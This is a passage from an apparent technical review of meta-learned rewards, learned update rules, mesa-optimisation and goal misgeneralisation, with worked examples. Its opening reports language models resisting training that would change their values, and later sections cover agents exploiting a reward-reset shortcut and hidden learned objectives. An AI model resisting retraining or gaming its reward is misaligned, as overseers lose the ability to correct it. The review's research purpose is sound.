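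In constructed tests, researchers have seen some trained language models act in ways that would stop further training from changing their values. A realistic agent would do the same, but so might a network that had picked up the behaviour from human writing, without comparing possible futures. In theory, a realistic agent's resistance should depend on what it expects its successor to do, so it should not resist a change to its values that would leave the outcomes it cares about unchanged. A network with only a habit of resisting would probably resist that change too, so proposing one could help distinguish the two.

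## Experiments in which the reward itself is learned

In the formal models, an agent already has a utility function, and the question is whether it would keep it. In experiments on learned rewards, the designers write down a score for the task, and a training process then searches for the internal reward that best teaches a new agent to score well. This internal reward can differ from the designers' score and can change during an agent's lifetime, so these experiments bear directly on whether meta-learning can produce changeable goals.

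### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced the optimal reward problem in 2009, which is to find the intrinsic reward that leads a newly created learner to collect the most extrinsic reward over its lifetime. For example, a delivery robot that earns an extrinsic reward only when a parcel reaches the right desk may wander for days, learning nothing, before it earns its first reward. It would probably make its first delivery sooner if it also earned an intrinsic reward for picking up a parcel.

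Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, take as their objective the average discounted total of extrinsic reward in a lifetime:

$$G^{\text{life}} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T, \qquad J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T},\,\theta_0,\,\tau}\left[G^{\text{life}}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the numbers that define the intrinsic reward, $\theta_0$ for the random weights of a new policy, $\mathcal{T}$ for a task from the designers' range, and $\tau$ for everything that happens in a lifetime of $T$ steps. The rewards $r_1$ to $r_T$ are extrinsic, and $G^{\text{life}}$ does not include intrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward function therefore scores well only if agents that learn from it go on to do well at the task.

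*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) summarizes work in which Singh and colleagues treat primary rewards as the outcome of selection for evolutionary success. An animal's taste for sugar can help its descendants even if the animal knows nothing about reproduction. Singh and colleagues found good reward functions by exhaustive search, which restricted them to simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects.

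### Training a reward through the learner's updates

Zheng and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a gradient method that uses three neural networks. The policy chooses actions. The reward network takes as input the agent's whole lifetime so far, including past states, actions, extrinsic rewards and episode endings, and gives each new step an intrinsic reward. The lifetime value network predicts how much extrinsic reward the agent will earn in the rest of its lifetime. The policy learns only from the intrinsic reward.

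Training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a task and creates a policy with random weights $\theta$.
2. The policy acts for a few steps, between 4 and 16 depending on the environment. The reward network scores those steps, and a standard policy-gradient update, $\theta_k = \theta_{k-1} + \alpha\nabla_\theta J_\eta(\theta_{k-1})$, makes the well-rewarded actions more likely.
3. After five such updates, the program works out how a small change in $\eta$ would have altered the extrinsic reward, and it moves $\eta$ in the direction that increases it.
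4. The program also corrects the lifetime value network's predictions.
5. The same policy continues until its lifetime ends. The program then discards it and starts again with a new task and a new random policy, but keeps $\eta$.

Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times. They then tested the finished reward function by training new agents with it.

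The gradient in step 3 is called a meta-gradient because it passes through the learner's own updates:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \mathbb{E}\left[G^{\text{life}}_t \cdot \frac{\partial \log\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\partial\theta_t} \cdot \frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial\eta}\right]$$

The last factor measures how the policy's weights depend on the reward function that trained them. The middle factor measures how the probability of the chosen action depends on those weights. $G^{\text{life}}_t$ is the extrinsic reward the agent earned from time $t$ onward.

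A small example with invented numbers shows the chain. A learner chooses between objects A and C, taking A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. The designers' score is 1 for A and 0 for C. The intrinsic reward is $\eta$ for A and 0 for C, where $\eta$ starts at 0. The expected intrinsic reward is $p\eta$, and its slope in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)\eta = 0.25\eta$, so one update with step size 1 gives $\theta' = 0.25\eta$. The designers' expected score after the update is the new $p$, whose slope in $\theta'$ is also 0.25. The slope of that score in $\eta$ is therefore $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$, which is positive, so the outer loop raises the reward for A. If the designers' score for A were −1, the slope would be negative and the outer loop would lower the reward for A.

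The calculation never compares $\eta$ with the designers' score for A. It would raise the reward for entering an empty corner in the same way if learners who visited empty corners later scored better. The same chain rule can train other parts of a learning algorithm. For example, *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a coefficient that controls the policy's updates.

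A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, which is why Zheng and colleagues cut the calculation off after five. The cut by itself would make the reward short-sighted, since a visit in the first episode that helps in the thirtieth would get no credit. The lifetime value network $V_\phi$ fills this gap by estimating everything beyond the next $n$ steps:

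$$G^{\text{life}}_t \approx r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V_\phi(\tau_{t+n})$$

### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent moves up, down, left or right. They compared it with agents that learned from the extrinsic reward and with agents that received a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

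In Empty Rooms, the agent starts in one of four rooms and has to find an invisible goal. The goal stays in one cell for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves to a random cell in the next lifetime. New agents learned faster from the learned reward than from the extrinsic reward or the novelty bonus. The learned reward favoured unvisited cells until the agent found the goal, then favoured going straight back to it. The novelty bonus also encouraged exploration, but it kept drawing the agent away from the goal after exploration was no longer useful. Nobody programmed the learned reward to encourage exploration. It came to do so because unvisited cells might hold the goal, and it stopped once the agent found the goal because each lifetime had only one.

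Random ABC has three objects in a room of five by five cells. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object or after ten steps, and a lifetime has 50 episodes. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. The policy has no way of carrying these values from one episode to the next, but the reward network does. In the case that Zheng and colleagues illustrate, A is worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1:

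| Episode | Objects already tried | Object the learned reward favours | Extrinsic reward for reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | A | C | 0.1 |
| 3 | A and C | A | 0.2 |

If the agent tried C first, the learned reward favoured A in the second and third episodes. It was negative for B throughout.

An agent that follows this plan and then stays with A earns $0.2 + 0.1 + 48 \times 0.2 = 9.9$ over the lifetime, without discounting. It would have earned 10 by going to A every time, so checking C lowered its total by 0.1, but across many lifetimes checking gains far more than that. An agent that always takes C can expect $50 \times 0.25 = 12.5$. The better of A and C is worth about 0.396 on average, so an agent that tries both and keeps the better one can expect $0 + 0.25 + 48 \times 0.396$, about 19.25. Agents trained with the learned reward came close to a hand-written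 strategy of this kind.

Key-Box adds a key, which gives no reward itself but which the agent needs to open any of three boxes. The positions change in every episode, giving more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, whereas those trained on the learned reward became nearly optimal. The reward network had learned that the key comes first, which was true in every training lifetime. This is goal selection, because the key matters only as a means of opening a box.

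### A reward that turns negative before the task changes

The fourth world, Non-stationary ABC, comes closest to anticipatory goal change. A is worth 1 and C is worth −1, and they swap values every 250 episodes in a lifetime of 1,000. B stays at −0.5. Agents with the learned reward recovered quickly after a swap, while the other agents took longer. A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward for going to the favoured object turned negative, even though that object was still the best one. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, went up.

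The two-object example shows why this helps. The size of the learning step depends on $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 for a policy that takes A 99% of the time and 0.16, about sixteen times as large, for one that takes A 80% of the time. The less certain policy can therefore switch to C much faster once C becomes the better choice. But with values of 1 and −1, it earns only 0.6 per episode before the swap, instead of 0.98. A reward function chosen only to maximize return in the current episode would never favor that policy, but over a whole lifetime the faster switch can more than make up for the earlier loss.

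This anticipation depends on a fixed schedule. The swap came every 250 episodes in training, and the reward network receives the history of episode endings, so it had enough information to learn when a swap was due. Nothing else in the world indicated that A was about to lose its value. To test whether the system can judge when a change is warranted, an experimenter could move the swap to an unpredictable episode or leave it out. A network that had learned only the schedule would then abandon an object that was still good.

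Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When they gave the reward network only the current step instead of the whole history, performance fell badly. Training for single-episode return instead of lifetime return did worse in Random ABC, Non-stationary ABC and Key-Box. In those worlds an agent may have to accept a bad episode to learn what an object is worth, and a single-episode objective discourages that exploration.

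### Transfer to different learners

A learned reward describes what to achieve, so it should remain useful to an agent with different actions or a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues tested this in Random ABC. In one test they reversed the movement actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. In another they added four diagonal moves. The learned reward still trained new agents successfully, because it depends on how the state changes and not on which action caused the change. It also worked for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, although it was learned with agents that used a different algorithm.

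Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with the two standard meta-learning designs, MAML and RL², which transfer knowledge about how to act. Both generalised poorly to the reversed actions. In the original worlds, however, RL² did better than the learned reward because its agents performed well from the start, while an agent with a learned reward began with random behaviour and had to learn from that reward. By the end of its lifetime, the agent with the learned reward had roughly caught up with RL², and it outperformed MAML.

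This is good evidence that a goal can be separated from the skills for reaching it. The goal stayed the same in these transfer tests, since the objects' values came from the same ranges as before. In training, B was never worth more than zero, and the learned reward steered agents away from it before they had tried it. If B were worth 1 in a new lifetime, the goal should change, but it probably wouldn't, because the agents would rarely reach B.

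### Learned rewards for a robot arm

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) trains a reward network without meta-gradients. It treats the network as a second agent whose actions are the rewards it gives to the learning agent. PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the network to increase the learning agent's return over its lifetime. This requires no information about how the learning agent updates itself, so that agent can be treated as a black box. The method avoids heavy computation and works with whatever algorithm the learning agent uses, though meta-gradients may give a less noisy training signal.

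The tests used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point, close a door or press a button. The target's position varied, and the agent could not observe it directly. Each new agent learned for 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, from the learned reward, a sparse reward for success, or a detailed reward that people had designed to guide it towards the target. Agents with the sparse reward made almost no progress. Those with the learned reward succeeded more often than those with the detailed one, and they did equally well on target positions that had not appeared in training.

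Pappalardo and colleagues used detailed rewards to score the outer loop during meta-training, so those rewards influenced the learned reward even though the reward network received only the sparse signal as input. The comparison therefore shows that meta-training can compress human guidance into a better teaching signal, but not whether a system could find such a signal without that guidance.

In a harder test, Pappalardo and colleagues trained the network on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window and sweeping a puck off a table, then tested it on five other kinds, including pulling a lever. The learned reward still improved random policies, but they succeeded much less often than on the training tasks. The researchers also had a network learn advantages, which are used to score each action separately without giving credit to the actions before it. This worked slightly better than learning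 rewards. They used only three runs for each learned signal.

### A shortcut that the search never saw

Metoyer's experiments tested whether a learned reward would resist an exploit that was missing from its training. They used MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles with keys and doors. Each candidate reward had four needs $h_k$, which an agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something or toggling a door or box. The intrinsic reward was the fall in a weighted sum of squared needs:

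$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \sum_k w_k\left(h_{k,t}^2 - h_{k,t+1}^2\right)$$

Metoyer searched over twelve numbers that set the reward's weights, the amount of relief from each event and the speed at which each need returned. Candidates were scored by how well agents learned two puzzles with this reward added to the task's own. Metoyer had published the hypotheses and tests before running the search, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction.

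The selected reward also helped on a third puzzle that was not used in the search. Averaged over training, agents with this reward succeeded in 46% of episodes, compared with 0.4% for agents that had only the task reward and 6% for agents with a novelty bonus. But only 4 of 20 agents learned to solve the puzzle reliably. All 20 did so with an older reward that Metoyer had designed by hand and connected to the specific key and locked door that mattered in that puzzle.

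Metoyer then trained new agents on one of the original puzzles, with an extra action that set all the needs to zero. Average success over training fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that agents had achieved there with no intrinsic reward. Each need starts at 0.5, so with the selected weights the first pickup gives an intrinsic reward of $0.632 \times 0.5^2 = 0.158$ and the first drop gives about 0.24. Setting the needs to zero at the first step gives 0.64, the most intrinsic reward an agent can collect in an episode.

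An agent would have done best by pressing reset once and then solving the puzzle. Most agents failed to learn this, and the formula suggests why. The needs for pickups, drops and toggles do not return within an episode, so those events earn no intrinsic reward after a reset. The agent then loses the signal that would have led it to the key. Metoyer cautions against describing the agents as obsessed with the button. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, fewer than the 14.3% expected if they had chosen randomly among seven actions.

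The reset changes the reward function's input but not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents also leaves this kind of change possible. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for selection, but this would help only with exploits that somebody had foreseen.

### Learning the update rule

DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*), learns more of the learning process than systems that learn only a reward function. Ordinary algorithms use hand-written equations to turn experience into changes in an agent's network. DiscoRL uses a second neural network, the meta-network, instead. The meta-network takes the agent's outputs and rewards as input and produces targets for the agent to move towards. Some targets are for the policy, and others are for predictions whose meaning nobody specified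 in advance. A large population of agents learns with the same meta-network, each in its own environment, and a meta-gradient adjusts the meta-network to improve the agents' performance. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* described an earlier system that also learned both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and another, Disco103, on a wider set of 103 environments. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, reports that Disco57 achieved an interquartile mean score of 13.86 on Atari, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. Both rules could train agents in environments not used to discover them, such as the survival game Crafter and the puzzle game Sokoban. Some of the new predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards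 and how uncertain the policy would soon be.

DiscoRL doesn't change the reward it gets from the environment. If Disco103 trained the delivery robot, the robot might learn to earn points sooner, but the same things would earn points. So learning a more flexible part of the algorithm doesn't bring an agent closer to choosing its goals. According to the reader's summary, people also designed the agent's architecture, the form of its updates and the way the meta-network learns.

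Two later studies tested how far such rules depend on where they came from. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) repeated the discovery procedure on sixteen games with randomly generated dynamics and rewards. The resulting rule trained agents better than its untrained version did on all 26 test games, six of which were human-designed. DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, still did better on most of the 26, including all six human-designed games. Results also varied between agents trained with the same rule. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while two others scored 19 and 34. The study shows that training on random goals can improve a rule, but not how good such a rule could become, because Gaspard ran the discovery only once and with far less computing power than DeepMind used.

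The other study, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), gave agents partners that were also learning. Agents using Disco103 behaved differently from those using a standard multi-agent algorithm. The researchers varied the network size and the partners' training, and ran 432 trials with different learning settings. They concluded that the difference came from the discovered rule itself. So a learned rule can have tendencies that appear only in conditions that were absent when it was discovered.

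People may find those tendencies hard to spot by reading the rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of producing learned losses, update rules and optimisers. Asking a language model to propose code needed few trials and produced readable algorithms that often worked well in new environments, as long as the model had a good algorithm to start from. This approach failed badly on a learned optimiser with about 20 inputs. Training a neural network worked best with many inputs and long histories, but the result was almost impossible to interpret. Goldie and colleagues trained each algorithm only once and did not study learned rewards. If the same trade-off applies to rewards, those learned by Zheng and colleagues' method would be hard to interpret, because its best results depend on a network that takes the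 agent's whole lifetime history as input.

### Does the agent change its own goals?

In each of these approaches, designers leave some parts for training to determine and fix the rest:

| Approach | What training determines | What designers fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned by meta-gradients | how a lifetime's history sets the current reward | the extrinsic score, the range of tasks and the inner learning algorithm |
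| Black-box learned reward | the same, for a robot arm | the detailed score for the outer loop, the tasks and the inner algorithm |
| Searched needs | twelve numbers in a formula | the four events, the formula, the task reward and the inner algorithm |
| DiscoRL | how experience changes the agent's network | the reward in every environment, the architecture and the form of the updates |

Whether the agents in Zheng and colleagues' experiments change their own goals depends partly on what counts as the agent. The policy alone does not change its own goals, because another network supplies its reward. If the agent includes both networks, its working reward changes in response to its own experience, without human intervention. This second description seems fairer, since the system can't keep learning without the reward network.

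Even then, the change is not goal replacement. The learned reward in Random ABC shifts from A to C and back because the system is finding out which object scores highest under the designers' reward. This is goal inference, and choosing which object to try next is goal selection. In Non-stationary ABC the designers change the objects' values, but the system's overall objective is still to earn extrinsic reward over a lifetime. After meta-training, one fixed function $r_\eta(\tau)$ determines every shift in the working reward. The reward network also keeps receiving the extrinsic reward as input, so somebody must keep providing that score for it to adapt to.

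An external origin, however, is not enough to disqualify a learned reward. Evolution shaped human drives by a criterion that no human chose, and people still regard many of their goals as their own. But people can also examine a drive and decide to resist it. Zheng and colleagues' system falls short of self-generated motivation because it cannot evaluate its reward function, or the objective that produced it, and reject either one.

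In the more recent *Meta-TTRL* (2026), an image-generating model writes its own rubric while in use, scores several candidate images against it and updates its weights towards the better ones, with no outside supervision. Because the rubric is meant to judge how well the images meet a request, writing it is closer to goal inference than to goal replacement. The model's judgement of its own work may be biased, so the system compares candidates with one another instead of relying on their absolute scores. A shared bias could survive that comparison, though, and the system would be unlikely to detect it without outside feedback.

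An agent can also appear to change its goal without a learned reward. RL² explored and then exploited in the same grid worlds, and did it better, with no separate reward network. *MAGE* (2026) trains language-model agents to improve over several episodes using a hand-written reward equal to each episode's score minus the previous episode's. An agent that scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 receives 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. Someone who saw only an agent try one approach and then another could not tell which of these mechanisms was responsible.

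A separate reward network may still make goals easier to correct. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward worked with agents that had different actions and learning algorithms, so an operator could in principle replace the reward network and let the policy relearn. RL² has no separate part to replace, because the same weights hold the goal and the skills. The policy in Zheng and colleagues' system also can't resist a replacement, because none of its actions affect the reward network's weights, and it has no reason to resist, because it doesn't predict how a new reward would change its behaviour. Much depends on the policy having no action that affects its reward. When Metoyer's reset button gave agents such an action, they used it, though nothing in their training had prepared them to protect or attack a goal.

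## Experiments on how learned goals carry over to new situations

An RL² agent has no separate reward network to inspect, so researchers have to infer its goals from its behavior in unfamiliar situations or from the activity inside its network.

### Changing course with fixed weights

RL² stores what it learns about a task in the network's running internal state, called the hidden state. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained the network to maximise total reward over all the episodes of a task, so it gets more reward if it finds out early what the task rewards. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the need to explore is therefore implicit in the objective, so nobody has to program it.

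In one test, the agent had two episodes to find a target in the same random maze. Successful runs took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. In mazes larger than any in training, the averages were 180 and 152. The weights were the same in both episodes, so the improvement came from the hidden state. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

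Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the hidden state acts as a belief about which task the agent is in. They gave the agent ten pulls on two levers, only one of which gave a reward. They also trained a second agent whose memory they wiped after every pull, but from the second pull on, its input included which lever was rewarded. Both agents averaged 9.5 points, the expected score for one random pull followed by nine correct ones. The two agents also behaved alike in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. These results show that a belief about the task is enough to explain the behaviour, though the network could be storing other things.

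A noisier version, with invented numbers, shows how such a belief can redirect an agent. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the agent starts with no opinion about which is which. After each pull, it multiplies its belief in each task by the probability of the result under that task, then rescales the beliefs so they sum to 1. If lever A gives a reward twice, the agent's belief that A is the good lever rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.94. If A then fails three times, the belief falls to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the agent moves to B. This is goal inference, because the agent is trying to collect as much reward as it can throughout, even though an observer would see it drop one goal and take up another.

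The belief can only cover tasks like those in training. Alver and Precup use this to explain an earlier finding that an RL² agent trained to walk a simulated ant forwards could not walk it backwards. They give a similar explanation for poor results on Meta-World, which tests agents on robot tasks missing from their training. The same problem could arise within a lifetime. In the original lever test, one payout shows which lever to pull from then on. If an experimenter swapped the levers after the fifth pull, the network would encounter something that could not happen in any task it had trained on, and nothing in its training would determine how it responds.

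### Changing the weights

MAML stores what it learns in the weights instead. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, write its inner step on task $i$ and the aim of its outer loop as

$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta'_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the starting weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the loss on task $i$. Suppose a single number $\theta$ determines which way a robot turns at a fork. The correct value is −1 (left) for one task and 1 (right) for another, and the loss is the squared distance from the correct value. With $\alpha = 0.25$, one step moves $\theta$ halfway to the correct value. If $\theta$ starts at 1, the loss after one step is 0 on the right-hand task and 1 on the left-hand task, an average of 0.5. If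 $\theta$ starts at 0, the loss after one step is 0.25 on both. The outer loop therefore moves $\theta$ towards 0, where the robot is good at neither task but can learn either one quickly.

In reinforcement learning, a new task may be a new goal in a familiar environment. The agent makes a few attempts, uses the rewards to estimate the gradient, and updates its weights. This takes more experience than updating a hidden state, but this inner loop is a general learning rule, so the agent can keep updating its weights for a goal unlike any in training, even if its starting weights suit that goal poorly.

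Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, present a variant called MetODS, in which a layer of the network rewrites its own weights while the agent acts. It alternates between two operations. The read operation passes the current activity $v$ through the weights $W$, and the write operation turns that activity into a change in the weights:

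$$\text{read: } \sigma(Wv) \qquad\qquad \text{write: } \alpha \odot (v \otimes v)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, $v \otimes v$ strengthens connections between units that are active together, and $\alpha$ (no longer a step size) sets how easily each connection changes. The activity includes the latest reward. The layer repeats the two operations several times per step, so the change depends on the existing weights as well as on the reward. Chalvidal and colleagues tested the layer on the Harlow task, in which a first guess reveals which of two objects brings a reward. The weights settled into one of two patterns, depending on whether the first guess had been right.

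MetODS literally modifies itself, but it doesn't choose its modifications. The outer loop learns $\alpha$ and the other coefficients of the update rule, and the layer then applies that rule at every step without comparing possible successors, so Omohundro's argument for goal preservation doesn't apply. Chalvidal and colleagues consider generality, which includes transfer to tasks with unfamiliar rewards, the hardest property for current meta-reinforcement learning to achieve.

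### Could training produce an optimiser with its own objective?

In all three designs, people know what the outer loop rewards. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, argued that the network the loop produces might still pursue something else. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally among outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

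A training process, the base optimiser, selects networks by their score on a base objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training may select a network that plans, which they call a mesa-optimiser, because on some tasks planning may score better than only reacting. A planner needs an objective to rank its plans. Programmers don't write this mesa-objective, and training favours any objective that leads to good scores in the training environments. On this account, the network's actions depend on the mesa-objective alone once training ends.

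Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent whose objective is "reach a door" and one whose objective is "reach something red" would earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the second agent would navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects. They also draw an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children, though they warn that the comparison fails when examined closely.

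Hubinger and colleagues present all this as a possibility. They say that researchers understand very little about what conditions produce mesa-optimisers, and that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that learned optimisation is common. It counts RL² as learned optimisation and lists four conditions under which it emerges: observations that correlate with reward, observations that correlate with past actions, a memory, and a range of tasks. Most reinforcement learning meets these conditions, because even a single maze is a range of tasks if the starting position varies. But an agent can meet all four without being an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. For example, the lever agent updates a belief and pulls the lever it favours, which requires no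 search through plans.

Conjecture's case for planning rests mainly on the form of the ideal solution. If $h$ is the agent's history and $\psi$ is a possible task, an ideal agent would choose actions with probability

$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_\psi P(a \mid \psi, h)\,P(\psi \mid h)$$

That is, it would consider the best action for each task it might be facing and weight that action by how likely the task is. This resembles planning, but Conjecture concedes that a network might learn shortcuts that approximate the weighted sum, and that the behavioural evidence for learned planning was weak in 2023.

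The evidence for internal search has since become stronger in at least one small system. Taufeeque et al. and Bush et al. studied the internals of an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that it had learned to plan many moves ahead, searching both forwards and backwards. So ordinary training can produce internal search. It is less clear that the agent has a separate objective that someone could replace, since Sokoban offers no other goal to redirect it to.

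### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can pursue the wrong goal whether or not it contains an optimiser. Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

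The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only coins, but nothing in the training levels distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

Success rates can hide whether an agent learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, it is plausible that the standard agent was only better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, rather than partly seeking coins. The paper also reports tests of an agent called ACE, which kept learning in the new levels without receiving rewards. ACE would turn back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent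 stayed stuck. An agent may therefore be able to detect that two goals no longer call for the same actions and reconsider which to pursue, but this result comes from one game and from the method's developers.

### What later training does to an earlier goal

Developers often train a system in several stages, and a later stage may be meant to give it a different goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to the earlier goal. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of those agents on a second object, for 108 agents in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

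Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes each, and some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. Nothing in training required consistent choices between such objects, but the agents were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to fit a score for each object. In the remaining pairs where the agent had a clear preference, the scores predicted it about 90% of the time.

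The training object's shape usually influenced these preferences more than its colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Image-processing networks like the ones these agents use are known to favour shape, so other designs might favour other features.

Later training did not erase earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with only a weak preference for the new feature, so the order of the stages mattered.

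Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model called latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten numbers, $w$, although the real network has 4.8 million weights. An object's features are a list of ones and zeros, $\phi$, and its value to the agent is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ determines how strongly each feature influences learning and how far features are confused with one another. Training raises the value of the goal object to a target, $1/\tau$, and stops there. If no other object is present, the result is approximately

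$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\,S^T\phi$$

The model spreads any shortfall in value over the features of the current goal. Suppose that all features are equally influential, that they start at 0, and that the target is 1. An agent that trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross ends up as follows:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
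|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The agent has only the other 0.5 left to learn, and it credits half of that to red. It now reaches red crosses reliably, so the second stage looks like a success. But a red cross is worth 1 to the agent, while a red diamond is worth 1.25. This simplified model implies that if the agent met both, it would go for the red diamond, its old goal.

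The full model, with all its settings fitted to data, correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training. Settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training also gave useful predictions for agents with two. However, a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze, and trained each agent once.

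These results suggest that when a developer uses further training to replace a goal, the old goal may remain unnoticed until a situation brings it out. In the model, when a second, unrewarded object is present, the training equation has an extra term that lowers the value of that object's features. Showing the agent its old goal during the second stage, without rewarding the agent for reaching it, should therefore weaken the old preference, although the developer would need to know what the old goal was.

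### Training against the worst case

Langosco and colleagues prevented misgeneralisation in CoinRun by making 2% of the training levels ones where the coin was elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how training could make better use of such levels when they are even rarer. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can do as well as possible by a proxy goal and still do badly by the true one. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible policy there:

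$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises average value over the training levels. Minimax training instead minimises regret on the levels where the policy's regret is greatest.

In a hypothetical maze task, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that pursues the proxy goal of always going to the corner averages 0.99, only 0.01 below the best possible average. In the other 1% of levels, its regret (the gap between its reward and the best possible reward) is 1, the largest possible. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the best, ordinary training, which maximizes average reward, could accept this mouse. Minimax training could not, because it minimizes worst-case regret, which is 1 for this mouse.

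The paper's two theorems generalise this example. Theorem 1 shows that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the error allowed in training, some policy that is good enough in training will pursue the proxy after deployment. The training objective therefore permits such a policy, though the theorem doesn't establish that training will find it. Theorem 2 shows that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average value under the true goal after deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

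In practice, a second process, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels. One method replays high-regret levels, and the other also edits them to produce similar ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested training with none.

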